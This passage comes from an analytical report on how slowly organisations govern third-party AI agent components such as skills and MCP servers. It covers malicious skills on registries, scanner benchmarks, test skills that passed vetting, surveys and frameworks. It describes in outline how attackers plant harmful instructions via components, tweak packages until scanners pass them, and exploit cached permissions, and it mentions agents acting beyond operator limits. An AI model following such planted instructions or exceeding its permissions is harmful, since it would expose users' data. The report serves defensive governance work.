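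Two accounts published 552 of the 627 malicious skills, and all 552 had gone by July. A registry can remove hundreds of skills with one decision about an account, so the other 75 are a harder test of its vigilance. ClawHub did much less well on these, with 23 (31 per cent) still identifiable. The 19 labelled malicious may have done little further harm, since ClawHub's practice was to block downloads of skills it judged malicious.

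An earlier report from the security company Snyk, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), confirmed 76 malicious skills in a historical copy of ClawHub. Similarly, eight of them were still available to install when Snyk published the report on 5 February.

Measuring how fast a registry cleans up requires knowing when each skill was published, first reported and removed. The public record has those dates for only a few skills, including the one that JFrog reported, which stayed available for about two months afterwards. For the 627, the record shows only that ClawHub had removed nearly all of them by mid-July.

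### What the tools can now do

A count of listings does not distinguish a calculator from a payment tool. Stein sorted 177,436 MCP tools by whether they let an agent read data, reason about it or change something outside itself. The last group, which Stein calls action tools, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Action tools make up only 36 per cent of published tools, so on average they are downloaded more than the others.

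Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. They make up 14 per cent of published tools but 45 per cent of downloads. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, though some can move money.

A count of servers would not show how this affects lag. A company that wrote its rules for MCP in late 2024 was dealing mainly with tools that looked things up. If it took fifteen months to enforce those rules everywhere, then by the time it finished, most downloads were for tools that take actions. The control might work as designed and still be unsuited to those tools, because a mistaken payment is harder to correct than a mistaken search.

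Stein's usage figures cover 3,854 of the 19,388 servers in the dataset and leave out servers that run on a publisher's own machines. Software development accounts for 90 per cent of the downloads. The trend therefore mostly reflects what programmers were trying out, and usage could be quite different in an office that connects its agents to hosted services. Stein also recorded each server's tools only once, so the data can't show how often servers gained new capabilities after people installed them.

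New servers are also getting easier to write. The share of new servers with signs of help from an AI coding agent rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. Stein detected this help only where the agent had left a label in the project's files or history, so the true share is probably higher. Unless reviewing speeds up as well, each reviewer will have more code to check.

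### Test components that got through

Counts don't show whether a registry would reject a bad component. The security company OX Security tested this, and its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that nine of eleven MCP registries accepted its test entry. The company's summary for security managers, *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, adds that they did so "with no review".

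The result is plausible, given that MCP does not require review, but the only evidence for it is the company's own account. OX Security does not say which registries accepted the entry or when it ran the test, so nobody can repeat it or ask the nine registries for their accounts. Without the names, readers also cannot tell whether the two that refused were the large registries that most people use. The company sells protection against this kind of problem and announced new product features alongside the findings.

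A test like this shows that a control was missing on one day. It would be more useful for measuring governance lag if somebody submitted a similar entry to the same registries every three months and published the results. The date each registry first refused the entry would then give an end date for the lag.

In June 2026 the company AIR (Air Security) went further and got its test skill onto users' machines. In this demonstration, described earlier, the harmful instructions arrived from an outside web page after the scan. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a skill marketplace with about 36,000 GitHub stars accepted the skill after a few days, and that AIR then advertised it on Instagram. The skill only collected each user's email address. By AIR's count, it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

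No outside source has confirmed that number or AIR's claim that it could have taken full control of every agent. AIR was launching a marketplace of vetted skills at the time. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the figure to the company, so this second news report does not independently confirm it.

The evidence for the weakness itself is stronger. Three weeks earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had bypassed ClawHub's detector, a scanner from Cisco and all three scanners on the skills.sh registry. The Hacker News explains that these tools check only the package they are given, and an attacker can keep changing a package until it passes. Even if AIR reached only a few hundred agents, the marketplace accepted the skill and the scanners cleared it.

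A company that blocked every skill lacking a clean scan would still have allowed AIR's skill, and would have found the gap only by testing the block.

### How well scanners agree with people

Scanners are still the obvious way to cut the 87 hours. The time they can save depends on how many bad skills they miss and how many good ones they flag.

Xiong and Zhang compared three of ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. One uses a language model, one applies fixed rules, and the third is VirusTotal. Two people with experience in software security labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They flagged 69. The language-model scanner's sensitivity, meaning the share of the skills flagged by people that it also flagged, was 61.06 per cent. VirusTotal's was 25.11 per cent and the fixed-rule scanner's 21.67 per cent. Among the skills that none of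 the three had flagged, people would have flagged about 24 per cent. (All these figures are weighted to match the pool that the 180 came from.)

A flag here meant a definite concern that deserved human review, which covers more than malice. A malware scanner could therefore miss many of the flagged skills and still work as intended.

The figures also aren't representative of ClawHub as a whole. The 180 skills came from a pool of only 276, because Xiong and Zhang wanted to be certain that the people and the scanners were looking at the same files. A skill qualified only if it was in an archive frozen on 20 March, its latest version matched the archived one, and every file was present and identical. That excluded all skills published later, which made up more than half of the June registry, and any updated since. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the listings old enough to qualify were in the pool.

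Skills that nobody has changed for three months may well differ from the rest. They could be simpler, or abandoned. The weighting extends the results from 180 cases only to the 276. The scanners had flagged 44 per cent of the pool, compared with 39 per cent of the listings that all three covered. These similar rates are mildly reassuring, but they don't show how often the scanners were right outside the pool.

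### What happens on a larger test

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is a bigger comparison, testing nine scanners in twelve configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. Most of the malicious skills were artificial, and the team kept only those whose harmful behaviour worked when an agent ran them. None of the scanners was the team's own, which makes this the best independent evidence available on how the tools compare.

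The share of malicious skills detected ranged from 8.7 to 98.4 per cent. The table shows five of the twelve configurations. Its last two columns are calculated by applying each scanner's results to 349 new listings a day. The calculation assumes that 0.95 per cent of listings are malicious, as in Zhao and colleagues' collection, and that a person takes 15 minutes to check each alert.

| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | Benign skills flagged | Alerts a day | Hours of checking a day |
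|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% | 84 | 21 |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 130 | 32 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 56 | 14 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 8 | 2 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.3 |

With the most sensitive scanner, about 3 of the 84 daily alerts would be real. Checking them all would be tedious and easy to do badly, but it would take about four full-time reviewers instead of fifteen. On these numbers, a registry of ClawHub's size could afford to have a person check every alert. With VirusTotal, it would need almost no reviewers but would miss nearly four in five malicious skills.

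These rates would not carry over exactly to a live registry. The artificial attacks are much more varied than those criminals have used so far, and the benign skills may be easier or harder to judge than ordinary uploads. Attackers can also test a skill against a scanner and change it before uploading, whereas the skills in a benchmark stay the same.

A scanner's rank can depend heavily on the test material. When Guo and colleagues used only the 703 malicious skills that came from real registries, VirusTotal's detection rate rose by 66 points and it moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. Two accounts had published 81 per cent of those skills, and most of them led to conventional malware. A scanner that recognises last winter's campaign will score well on a test drawn mainly from it. Guo and colleagues also found that most scanners did worse when the harm lay wholly in the written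 instructions. AI-Infra-Guard, for example, detected 99 per cent of attacks that used code but 75 per cent of those that used only text.

A scanner's detection rate also depends on the language model it uses. Zhao and colleagues tested eight detectors on 234 hand-checked skills, running those that need a language model with five different models. AI-Infra-Guard caught 94.0 per cent of the malicious skills with one model and 61.5 per cent with another. An organisation that switches its scanner to a cheaper model could therefore weaken its control even if its policy stays the same. Zhao and colleagues' own tool had the best overall score, with average detection of 95.2 per cent, but they evaluated it themselves on a test they had assembled.

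Tests of Snyk's detectors show how far a vendor's result can differ from an outside one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues wrote that Snyk's detectors for critical problems caught 90 to 100 per cent of confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. Guo and colleagues measured 28.7 per cent detection for Snyk Agent Scan, with 82 false alarms on 4,000 benign skills. They may have used a different version or setup, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. The larger problem is that Snyk's team found its malicious skills by manually confirming ones its own scan had flagged, and a detector will naturally score well on cases it helped to select. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues caution that the result holds only for their own test set.

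### When the scanners disagree

Running several scanners together is not a clear remedy, because on ClawHub they mostly flag different skills. In Koc and colleagues' data from 31 May, at least one of three scanners flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills, but all three flagged only 468 (0.69 per cent of all skills). Of the flagged skills, 81.9 per cent were flagged by only one scanner. Three weeks later, Xiong and Zhang used an overlapping set of scanners and found that all three flagged 446 of 61,990 skills.

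VirusTotal detects known malware in files, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector detects instructions and permissions that could be risky when an agent uses them. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's final automated review classified as malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 73 per cent and SkillSpector 7 per cent. Of the 25,504 classified as suspicious, VirusTotal had flagged 13 per cent and SkillSpector 75 per cent. Blocking only the skills that every scanner flags would let in most of the malicious ones, but blocking every skill that any scanner flags would exclude half the registry.

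Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs ClawHub, and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. Their labels come from the registry's own review, which is done by a language model, and they acknowledge that the labels in this release are not based on human judgement. The data can therefore show that the scanners disagree, but not which of them is right.

The review's "suspicious" label means that somebody should look at the skill before trusting it. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 25,504 skills with this label would take about 6,400 hours, or more than three years of one person's full-time work. A registry can attach the label within seconds of an upload, but a person may never decide whether to trust the skill.

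### One small firm's alerts

*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2 November 2026) reports a trial of SkillSpector at the authors' firm, Workloft. Alfred and Bob ran it on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, some already in use and others still in a catalogue, using only its fixed rules and not its language model. It raised 276 high or critical alerts, which is coincidentally also the size of Xiong and Zhang's pool.

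Alfred and Bob read all 276 alerts, and none pointed to anything malicious. Seven were accurate warnings about risky settings or about old skills that handled credentials badly. The other 269, or 97.5 per cent, were false. Some of the false alerts came from security tools that contained the patterns they were meant to block. Alfred and Bob had already set aside, without review, another 5,174 alerts that one rule produced on bundled software packages.

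They also planted ten harmful skills, and the scanner blocked nine. It would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items, so they treat a block as a reason for someone to review the item. SkillSpector's default pass mark, which uses an overall risk score, would have let through four of the ten planted skills.

This is one firm's account of its own test, with ten planted skills that its staff wrote, so the 90 per cent figure is very rough. The false alarms are easier to believe, because the firm had no product they would help to sell, and Guo and colleagues found high rates with other scanners. Though small, the trial is useful evidence about lag. A full scan took five minutes and 20 seconds. By the time it published, the firm had a check that runs before anyone installs a skill and a nightly scan that reports only findings nobody has reviewed. For a firm with about a hundred items to cover,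 the software was the quick part, and most of the effort went into reading the alerts and deciding which to believe.

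## What organisations say about their own readiness

Workloft, a small firm, could describe its control in detail because it had just built it. Evidence about larger organisations comes mainly from surveys in which managers describe their own companies. Most of the widely quoted figures come from four surveys published in 2026: Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise*, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* and Schellman's *2026 State of AI Governance*. None reports when a control over outside components began to work, so none measures governance lag directly.

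| Survey | Who paid | Who answered | When | Most quoted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Deloitte, a consultancy | 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries | August to September 2025 | 21% have a mature governance model for agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) | Token Security, which sells security for agents | 418 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | 82% found unknown agents in the past year |
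| AvePoint | AvePoint, which sells data governance software | 750 people responsible for information management, data security or AI | Published June 2026 | 86% delayed agent rollouts, by 5.92 months on average |
| Schellman | Schellman, an audit and certification firm | 525 US professionals who work with AI governance | April to May 2026 | 42% leave AI purchasing decisions to the head of IT |

Every sponsor sells help with the problem its survey describes. Token Security also helped write the CSA's questionnaire, although the CSA's analysts interpreted the answers.

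### What counts as mature

In Deloitte's survey, 21 per cent of companies reported having "a mature model for governance of autonomous agents". Deloitte prints the question under each of its charts, but it has no chart for this result and has not published the question's wording. In a later article, Deloitte gives examples of mature capabilities (limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and audit trails) but does not say whether respondents saw them. A company could have all three and still let its agents install any skill they found.

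The survey is also old for this subject. Deloitte finished collecting answers in September 2025, a month before Anthropic introduced skills. Only 23 per cent of the companies were using agents at least moderately at the time, so many of those without a mature model may have had little to govern. Deloitte doesn't report how many of that 23 per cent had a mature model.

Other surveys give very different figures for maturity, largely because they measure different things. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of more than 160 security leaders had mature safeguards for agents. In Schellman's survey, 27 per cent called their whole AI governance programme fully mature. AvePoint's figure for agents is 72.3 per cent, but it asked how well organisations used agents, which is weak evidence of how well they controlled them.

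Questions about particular measures are more useful. State of AI's *Everything You've Been Told About AI Governance Slowing You Down Is Wrong* (2026) reports Schellman's results for organisations with agents in testing or production. Of these, 57 per cent had policies specific to agents; 57 per cent had technical controls; 56 per cent carried out risk assessments, tests or audits; 54 per cent had assigned responsibility for agents' decisions; and 52 per cent had defined when a human must step in.

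A working control needs several of these measures at once, but Schellman doesn't publish the share of organisations that have all five. Based on the separate figures, that share could be anywhere from zero to 52 per cent. The figures also don't show whether a measure covers one team or every agent, which are different stages of a control.

### Who holds authority

Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of organisations leave decisions about buying and adopting AI to the chief information officer or head of IT, 16 per cent to a chief data or AI officer, and 10 per cent to the chief executive. *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) separately reports that 37 per cent hold the head of IT ultimately accountable when AI-related risks emerge.

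*Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) restates the 42 per cent as the share of organisations that give one role authority over AI governance. That is a broader claim than Schellman's. Authority over purchases doesn't necessarily include authority to block a component, and installing a free skill involves no purchase.

Stacklok surveyed 300 senior technical leaders in finance, retail and software about MCP servers for its *State of Model Context Protocol in Financial Services 2026* (2026). It asked, "Who primarily manages security and compliance for your MCP deployment?" Thirty-eight per cent named the security team, 28 per cent the AI or data platform team, 20 per cent engineering and 13 per cent business application teams. Only 1 per cent said nobody was the primary owner.

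Nearly every respondent could therefore name an owner, but others in the same company might have named a different one. Reporting on a survey by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer, Fortune (2026) describes boards and executives who disagree about who owns AI.

### Two meanings of 82 per cent

In the CSA survey, 68 per cent of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into AI agents. But 82 per cent had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41 per cent had done so more than once.

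Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi nevertheless report that the CSA survey found organisations had 82 per cent confidence in governing their agents but actively monitored only 47.1 per cent of them. Neither finding matches the CSA's published results. Both figures appear to come from Gravitee, a company that sells software for managing agents. SidClaw, in *88% of orgs had AI agent incidents*, a post on a developers' site, attributes the confidence figure to Gravitee's survey, in which 82 per cent of executives felt confident that existing policies protected them against unauthorised agent actions. The CSA's own 82 per cent figure is about unknown agents, and TechInformed, a trade publication, reports it that way. Most likely, the two surveys produced the same number and a later writer merged them.

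The 82 per cent figure can mislead even when quoted correctly. In the headline of its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) states that 82 per cent of enterprises have unknown agents, but the figure counts enterprises that have discovered agents they previously did not know about. In *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, an article for Token Security, Simko (2026) describes the result as covering any agent or "autonomous workflow" that staff created without the security, IT or governance teams knowing, which may include fairly simple automation. Respondents most often found these agents in internal automation or scripting environments.

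The monitoring figure has a different problem, because sources give it opposite meanings. Gravitee (2026) says in its press release that 47 per cent of agents are *not* actively monitored. Another developer's post, *52% of your enterprise AI agents are running without a security log* (t49qnsx7qt-kpanks), reports that 47.1 per cent *are* monitored or secured. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi use the number both ways in the same paper.

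Gravitee's totals don't settle whether 47 or 52.9 per cent of agents lack active monitoring. The company estimates that large US and British firms have three million agents, so the unmonitored total would be 1.41 million at 47 per cent and 1.59 million at 52.9 per cent. The press release refers to "more than 1.5 million" ungoverned agents, which fits the higher figure, and to "nearly half" of all agents, which fits the lower. Under both figures, about half of the agents lack active monitoring.

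### Are confident organisations wrong?

Gravitee's findings of high confidence and low monitoring can both be true, partly because the first is a share of executives and the second is a share of agents. A company with ten agents might closely monitor the four that can move money and ignore the six that summarise public documents. Its executives might have good reason to feel confident, even though it monitors only 40 per cent of its agents.

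Organisations may also mean different things by "monitoring". In the CSA survey, 59 per cent of organisations mostly monitored their agents periodically. Simko puts the share with continuous, real-time monitoring at 16 per cent. An organisation that checks its logs every Friday could truthfully say it monitors its agents, but it might not learn of a stolen credential for six days.

The answers also depend on who gives them. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 90 per cent of 292 executives were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools, while 52 per cent of employees admitted using unapproved ones. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), only 47 per cent of 306 security leaders were confident that they could identify all the AI agents in their environment. Security leaders probably know more about the gaps, but wording may explain part of the difference, because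 identifying *all* agents is a stricter test than having visibility into tools.

Two surveys on audit readiness show how much a question's wording can affect the result. Schellman found that 74 per cent of respondents believed their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit today. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports on a survey of nearly 1,000 senior US business leaders by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, in which 78 per cent lacked *full* confidence that they could pass an *independent* audit within 90 days, so at most 22 per cent were fully confident. A respondent who thought their organisation would probably pass could answer yes to Schellman and still be among Grant Thornton's 78 per cent.

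Overconfidence is easier to detect when the same people rate their readiness and report what they have in place. Schellman says on its report page that 74 per cent of enterprises call themselves audit-ready but only 27 per cent "actually are". This comparison is weak because the 27 per cent is also a self-rating, of full maturity, and no auditor checked either figure. A better comparison is with the share that had a formal AI governance policy, which was only 57 per cent according to Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026). At least 17 per cent of respondents must therefore have expected to pass an audit without such a policy.

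In the CSA survey, 68 per cent of respondents were highly confident in their visibility into agents and 82 per cent had discovered unknown agents. By the same arithmetic, at least half were in both groups. They may be overconfident, or they may have bought a discovery tool, found agents they didn't know about, and then had good reason to trust their visibility. To distinguish these cases, the CSA would have needed to ask whether the confidence or the discovery came first.

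In AvePoint's survey, 62 per cent of respondents who were "extremely confident" of preventing unauthorised access to data had experienced at least one AI-related case of it in the past year, compared with 72 per cent of those who were "very confident". These figures show that many confident organisations had incidents anyway, but they don't support AvePoint's suggestion that confidence may be a sign of risk. The more confident group was less likely to have had an incident, and the comparison has no figure for people who lacked confidence.

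The clearest evidence of overconfidence concerns least privilege. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, 94 per cent were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 per cent had done the work to ensure it. At least 61 per cent were therefore confident without having done that work. Those leaders had little basis for their confidence, although some of their agents may have had the right access through luck or cautious defaults.

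Organisations are overconfident about their readiness, but differences in respondents and definitions make the overconfidence look larger and more uniform than the evidence warrants. Reported incident rates depend just as much on definitions. One Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 65 per cent of organisations had an agent-related incident in the past year, while another put the share at 47 per cent. Gravitee's figure is 88 per cent, but it includes incidents that firms only suspected. None of these figures separates attacks through a third-party component from an agent's own mistakes.

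### What a six-month delay measures

AvePoint reports that data security or data management risks led 86 per cent of organisations to delay deploying agents, by an average of 5.92 months. If that average covers only those that delayed, the average for the whole sample is about 5.1 months.

The delay is how long organisations waited before a rollout. They may have used that time to build a control, or to tidy old files and discuss the budget. The leading causes in AvePoint's survey were concerns about exposing sensitive data, concerns about incorrect outputs, and uncertainty about business value. A company could resolve all three without deciding which MCP servers its agents may load.

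A hypothetical hospital plans to introduce agents in January but discovers that they could open staff records, and it spends until July correcting the permissions. In June it also starts work on a control over outside tools, which it finishes and tests the following March. The agents were delayed by six months and the control took nine months, with only one month of overlap. Another hospital might already have a suitable control and still wait six months for funding.

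A delay to the official rollout usually comes before governance lag begins, so it can shorten the lag if the organisation uses the time to build a control. It won't help with agents that staff set up on their own, and could even encourage staff to create them. Of AvePoint's respondents, 21.1 per cent didn't know whether employees were using unsanctioned tools to create agents.

AvePoint's *Why 9 in 10 Organizations Delay AI Deployment by Almost 6 Months* (2026) gives an average delay of 5.88 months for generative AI, almost the same as for agents. The average in the 2025 edition was also nearly six months, according to e-ChannelNews. AvePoint takes the similar delays for generative AI and agents as evidence that both face the same underlying data problems. The similarity could also arise because people who remember a long delay tend to call it about half a year.

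Most respondents to Deloitte's survey gave a longer estimate, expecting the key challenges in their priority AI projects to take more than a year to resolve. This forecast covers AI projects in general, including staff skills and infrastructure, so it isn't an estimate of how long a control takes to build either.

### Questions about components

Few surveys separate agents from the components they load, although the *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) found that 82.4 per cent of AI tools came from third-party packages. That figure is unrelated to the two earlier ones. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Age of Autonomous Action*, which appears to be the invitation to the Token Security survey, lists the creation and retirement of agents, unexpected agents, guardrails and oversight among its topics, but doesn't mention third-party components. It also says the survey has about 29 questions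 and takes five minutes, which gives respondents roughly ten seconds per question and no time to consult an inventory.

Schellman did ask about third-party AI. It found that 69 per cent of organisations were confident they could govern AI embedded in other companies' tools, but only 36 per cent of boards regularly discussed third-party AI risk. These questions are better suited to products from known suppliers than to skills copied from public registries.

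Stacklok's survey is the closest match, and it publishes its questions. Asked which security measures "are applied to your organization's use of MCP servers", 62 per cent of respondents chose role-based permissions, 55 per cent audit logging and monitoring, and 47 per cent network isolation. The options did not include the kinds of control postmark-mcp's users had needed, such as reviewing a server before use, keeping an approved list or pinning versions.

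Even these answers may describe plans as much as practice, because 59 per cent of Stacklok's respondents worked for organisations that were still evaluating or piloting MCP servers, and 39 per cent had no hands-on experience with them. Stacklok sells a platform for managing MCP servers. The options missing from its survey make the results less informative, but their absence does not obviously favour its product.

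A better survey would ask for dates, coverage and evidence:

- **Use.** How many outside MCP servers, skills and plugins did your agents load last month, and did you count them from logs or estimate? When did a quarter of your teams first have agents that used each type?
- **Enforcement.** If an employee tries to add an unapproved component today, what stops the agent from loading it? What share of your agents does that block cover?
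- **Changes.** What happens when the publisher releases a new version, or changes a hosted service without one?
- **Testing.** When did somebody last try to get an unapproved or altered component past the block, and what was the result?
- **Time.** On what dates did you adopt the rule, enforce it for one team, extend it to every agent and test it?

The last question would give a lag for each stage. Researchers should put the same questions to a security leader and an engineer in each organisation, accept "don't know" as an answer, and publish the full questionnaire. They could also check a sample of answers against logs. Some vendors already collect such data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight* describes an analysis by the security company Reco, based partly on records from its customers' systems. Such records can reveal a tool that managers have forgotten,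 but not whether anybody reviewed it before an agent first used it.

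## What frameworks and AI laws cover, and why they lag

Organisations can draw on several published documents to set rules for their agents' components. Three of the best known date from 2023 and 2024, before MCP existed. Two written specifically about agents followed in December 2025 and May 2026. All five cover third-party components in some form, but only the later two deal with components that an agent loads while it is running.

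### Five documents compared

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and lists outcomes without prescribing how to reach them. These include having policies on third-party software and data, planning for the failure of high-risk outside systems, regularly monitoring what third parties provide, and keeping an inventory of the organisation's AI systems.

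ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, followed that December. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. Its controls include a process for checking that suppliers' products and services fit the organisation's approach to responsible AI, and a record of the tools each AI system uses. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

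The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the only one of the five that is law. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement sets out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers who publish their components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

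A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties. They now begin in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, sixteen months later than planned, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. Skills came out in October 2025, so a company that waits for these duties to begin before checking the skills its recruitment agent loads will start 26 months after skills were released.

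OWASP, a non-profit software security group, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The fourth entry covers the agent supply chain, including tools, plugins, MCP servers and prompts that are malicious or have been tampered with. It recommends approved lists, SBOMs, signed descriptions of components, and pinning tools and prompts to a fingerprint of their exact contents. It also recommends an emergency switch that disables a compromised component everywhere at once, which would have helped with the malicious skills that survived in copies after ClawHub deleted them.

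The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies published their joint guidance in May 2026. Their five countries share intelligence under the Five Eyes arrangement.

| Document | Date | Timing relative to MCP's release | Status | Main provision on third-party components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | 22 months before | Voluntary | Policies, contingency plans and regular monitoring |
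| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | 11 months before | Voluntary, with certification | A process for checking suppliers |
| EU AI Act | August 2024 | 3 months before | Law, with the high-risk duties still to come | Written agreements with suppliers to high-risk systems, except for free and open-source components |
| OWASP agentic Top 10 | December 2025 | 13 months after | Voluntary | Approved lists, pinning, signed descriptions and an emergency switch |
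| Five Eyes guidance | May 2026 | 18 months after | Voluntary | A trusted registry, and a list of approved tools and versions |

### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

A short section of the guidance makes eleven recommendations for managing third-party components. An organisation should verify that components "originate from trusted sources and are up to date" before including them. It should restrict agents to an "approved allow list of tools and versions" and keep readable logs of how they use those tools. If an agent starts behaving unexpectedly, its permissions should be reduced automatically, and no agent should be able to change its own privileges.

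All eleven are voluntary. The agencies call them "recommended best practices", and set no deadline or penalty.

The recommendations supply most of what an organisational control needs. The allow list provides a decision rule and a way to enforce it, the logs provide a record, and another section recommends naming who owns the risk. But the agencies don't explain how to decide that a tool is secure, or how often checks must happen to count as "regularly verified". A company could recheck its list every week or every two years and say it follows the guidance either way.

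The section on components is in a chapter that the agencies describe as most relevant to developers and vendors, though they add that operators "may want to reference" it when choosing agents. A company that buys an agent and lets its staff add skills is an operator, so the advice it most needs is in a chapter written mainly for developers and vendors. However, a checklist at the end of the guidance does recommend supply chain risk management for third-party dependencies.

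The agencies' most useful advice for operators may be to check authority at every request, which would limit the harm from a component that changes after approval. In one of their invented scenarios, an organisation adds an outside scheduling component to a customer support agent without a thorough review and gives the component broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component and, because the agent still relies on the permission decisions it stored at start-up, can reach account-management functions that should have needed a fresh check each time.

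### NIST's work on agents

NIST is preparing more detailed material. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, released on 17 February 2026, promised research and guidelines "in the months ahead". The initiative covers industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. Any guidelines it produces will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

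The part most likely to help a security team, NIST's work on control overlays, had begun earlier. The overlays draw on SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with guidance, adapted from the catalogue's standard baselines. An overlay for agents would specify which existing controls to apply and what to change.

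NIST published the concept paper in August 2025 and proposed overlays for five uses, including single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026 it released an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was last updated on 20 October 2026, fourteen months after the concept paper, and lists no draft for agents.

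Work on identity is also at an early stage. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, asks companies what support they see for MCP and how existing identity standards might need to change for agents. Two blog posts followed, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. Better identity standards would help a company establish which agent called a tool and on whose authority, but not whether the tool was safe.

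On 9 November NIST released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a classification of attacks and defences. NIST (2026) says in a bulletin that this edition focuses on attacks on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary, so companies that want step-by-step instructions will need to wait for at least one more document.

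The word "super" in the overlay project's title comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told US departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Despite the new wording, the overlays are still meant for ordinary chatbots and forecasting models as well as agents. The NIST centre that leads the agent initiative, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

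ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, puts CAISSI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. This may have slowed the agent initiative, but it is less likely to explain the pace of the identity work, which belongs to a different part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory.

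CAISSI has continued to publish guidance, issuing NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) in October jointly with the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The ten practices are voluntary. They are intended mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say they may also suit organisations that deploy such agents.

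The document's main definition mostly excludes attacks through components. In an "SI control incident", an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that get past its operator's limits. If an attacker directed the action, the agencies count it as instructed. If a tool's description tricked the office assistant into copying every email to a stranger, the company would have a cybersecurity incident but probably not an SI control incident. Some of the document's practices would still help, particularly a strict list of the network addresses an agent may contact and a way to stop the agent quickly.

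### Whether the older documents miss agents

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, argues that AI frameworks and laws lag behind AI agents. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) sets out the dates of the main frameworks and concludes that "the major regulations predate agentic AI as a deployment paradigm", which it calls a structural gap in governance.

The dates support this for NIST's framework and the EU AI Act, but less so for another document on the Eticas list, version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which came out in September 2025, ten months after MCP. A rule can also cover things that didn't exist when it was written. The AI Act's provision on suppliers refers to "tools, services, components, or processes", which is broad enough to include an MCP server. The Act's treatment of open-source components is a bigger obstacle to covering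 MCP servers than its age.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues make a second criticism that is more relevant to security teams. At least 74 classifications of AI risk exist, and almost all of them name risks without showing how to test a real system for them. An instruction to monitor third-party resources also doesn't specify which test a reviewer should run on a skill or what result should block it. Eticas keeps most of its own thresholds private and benefits from this criticism because it sells this kind of testing, but readers can check the criticism against the frameworks themselves.

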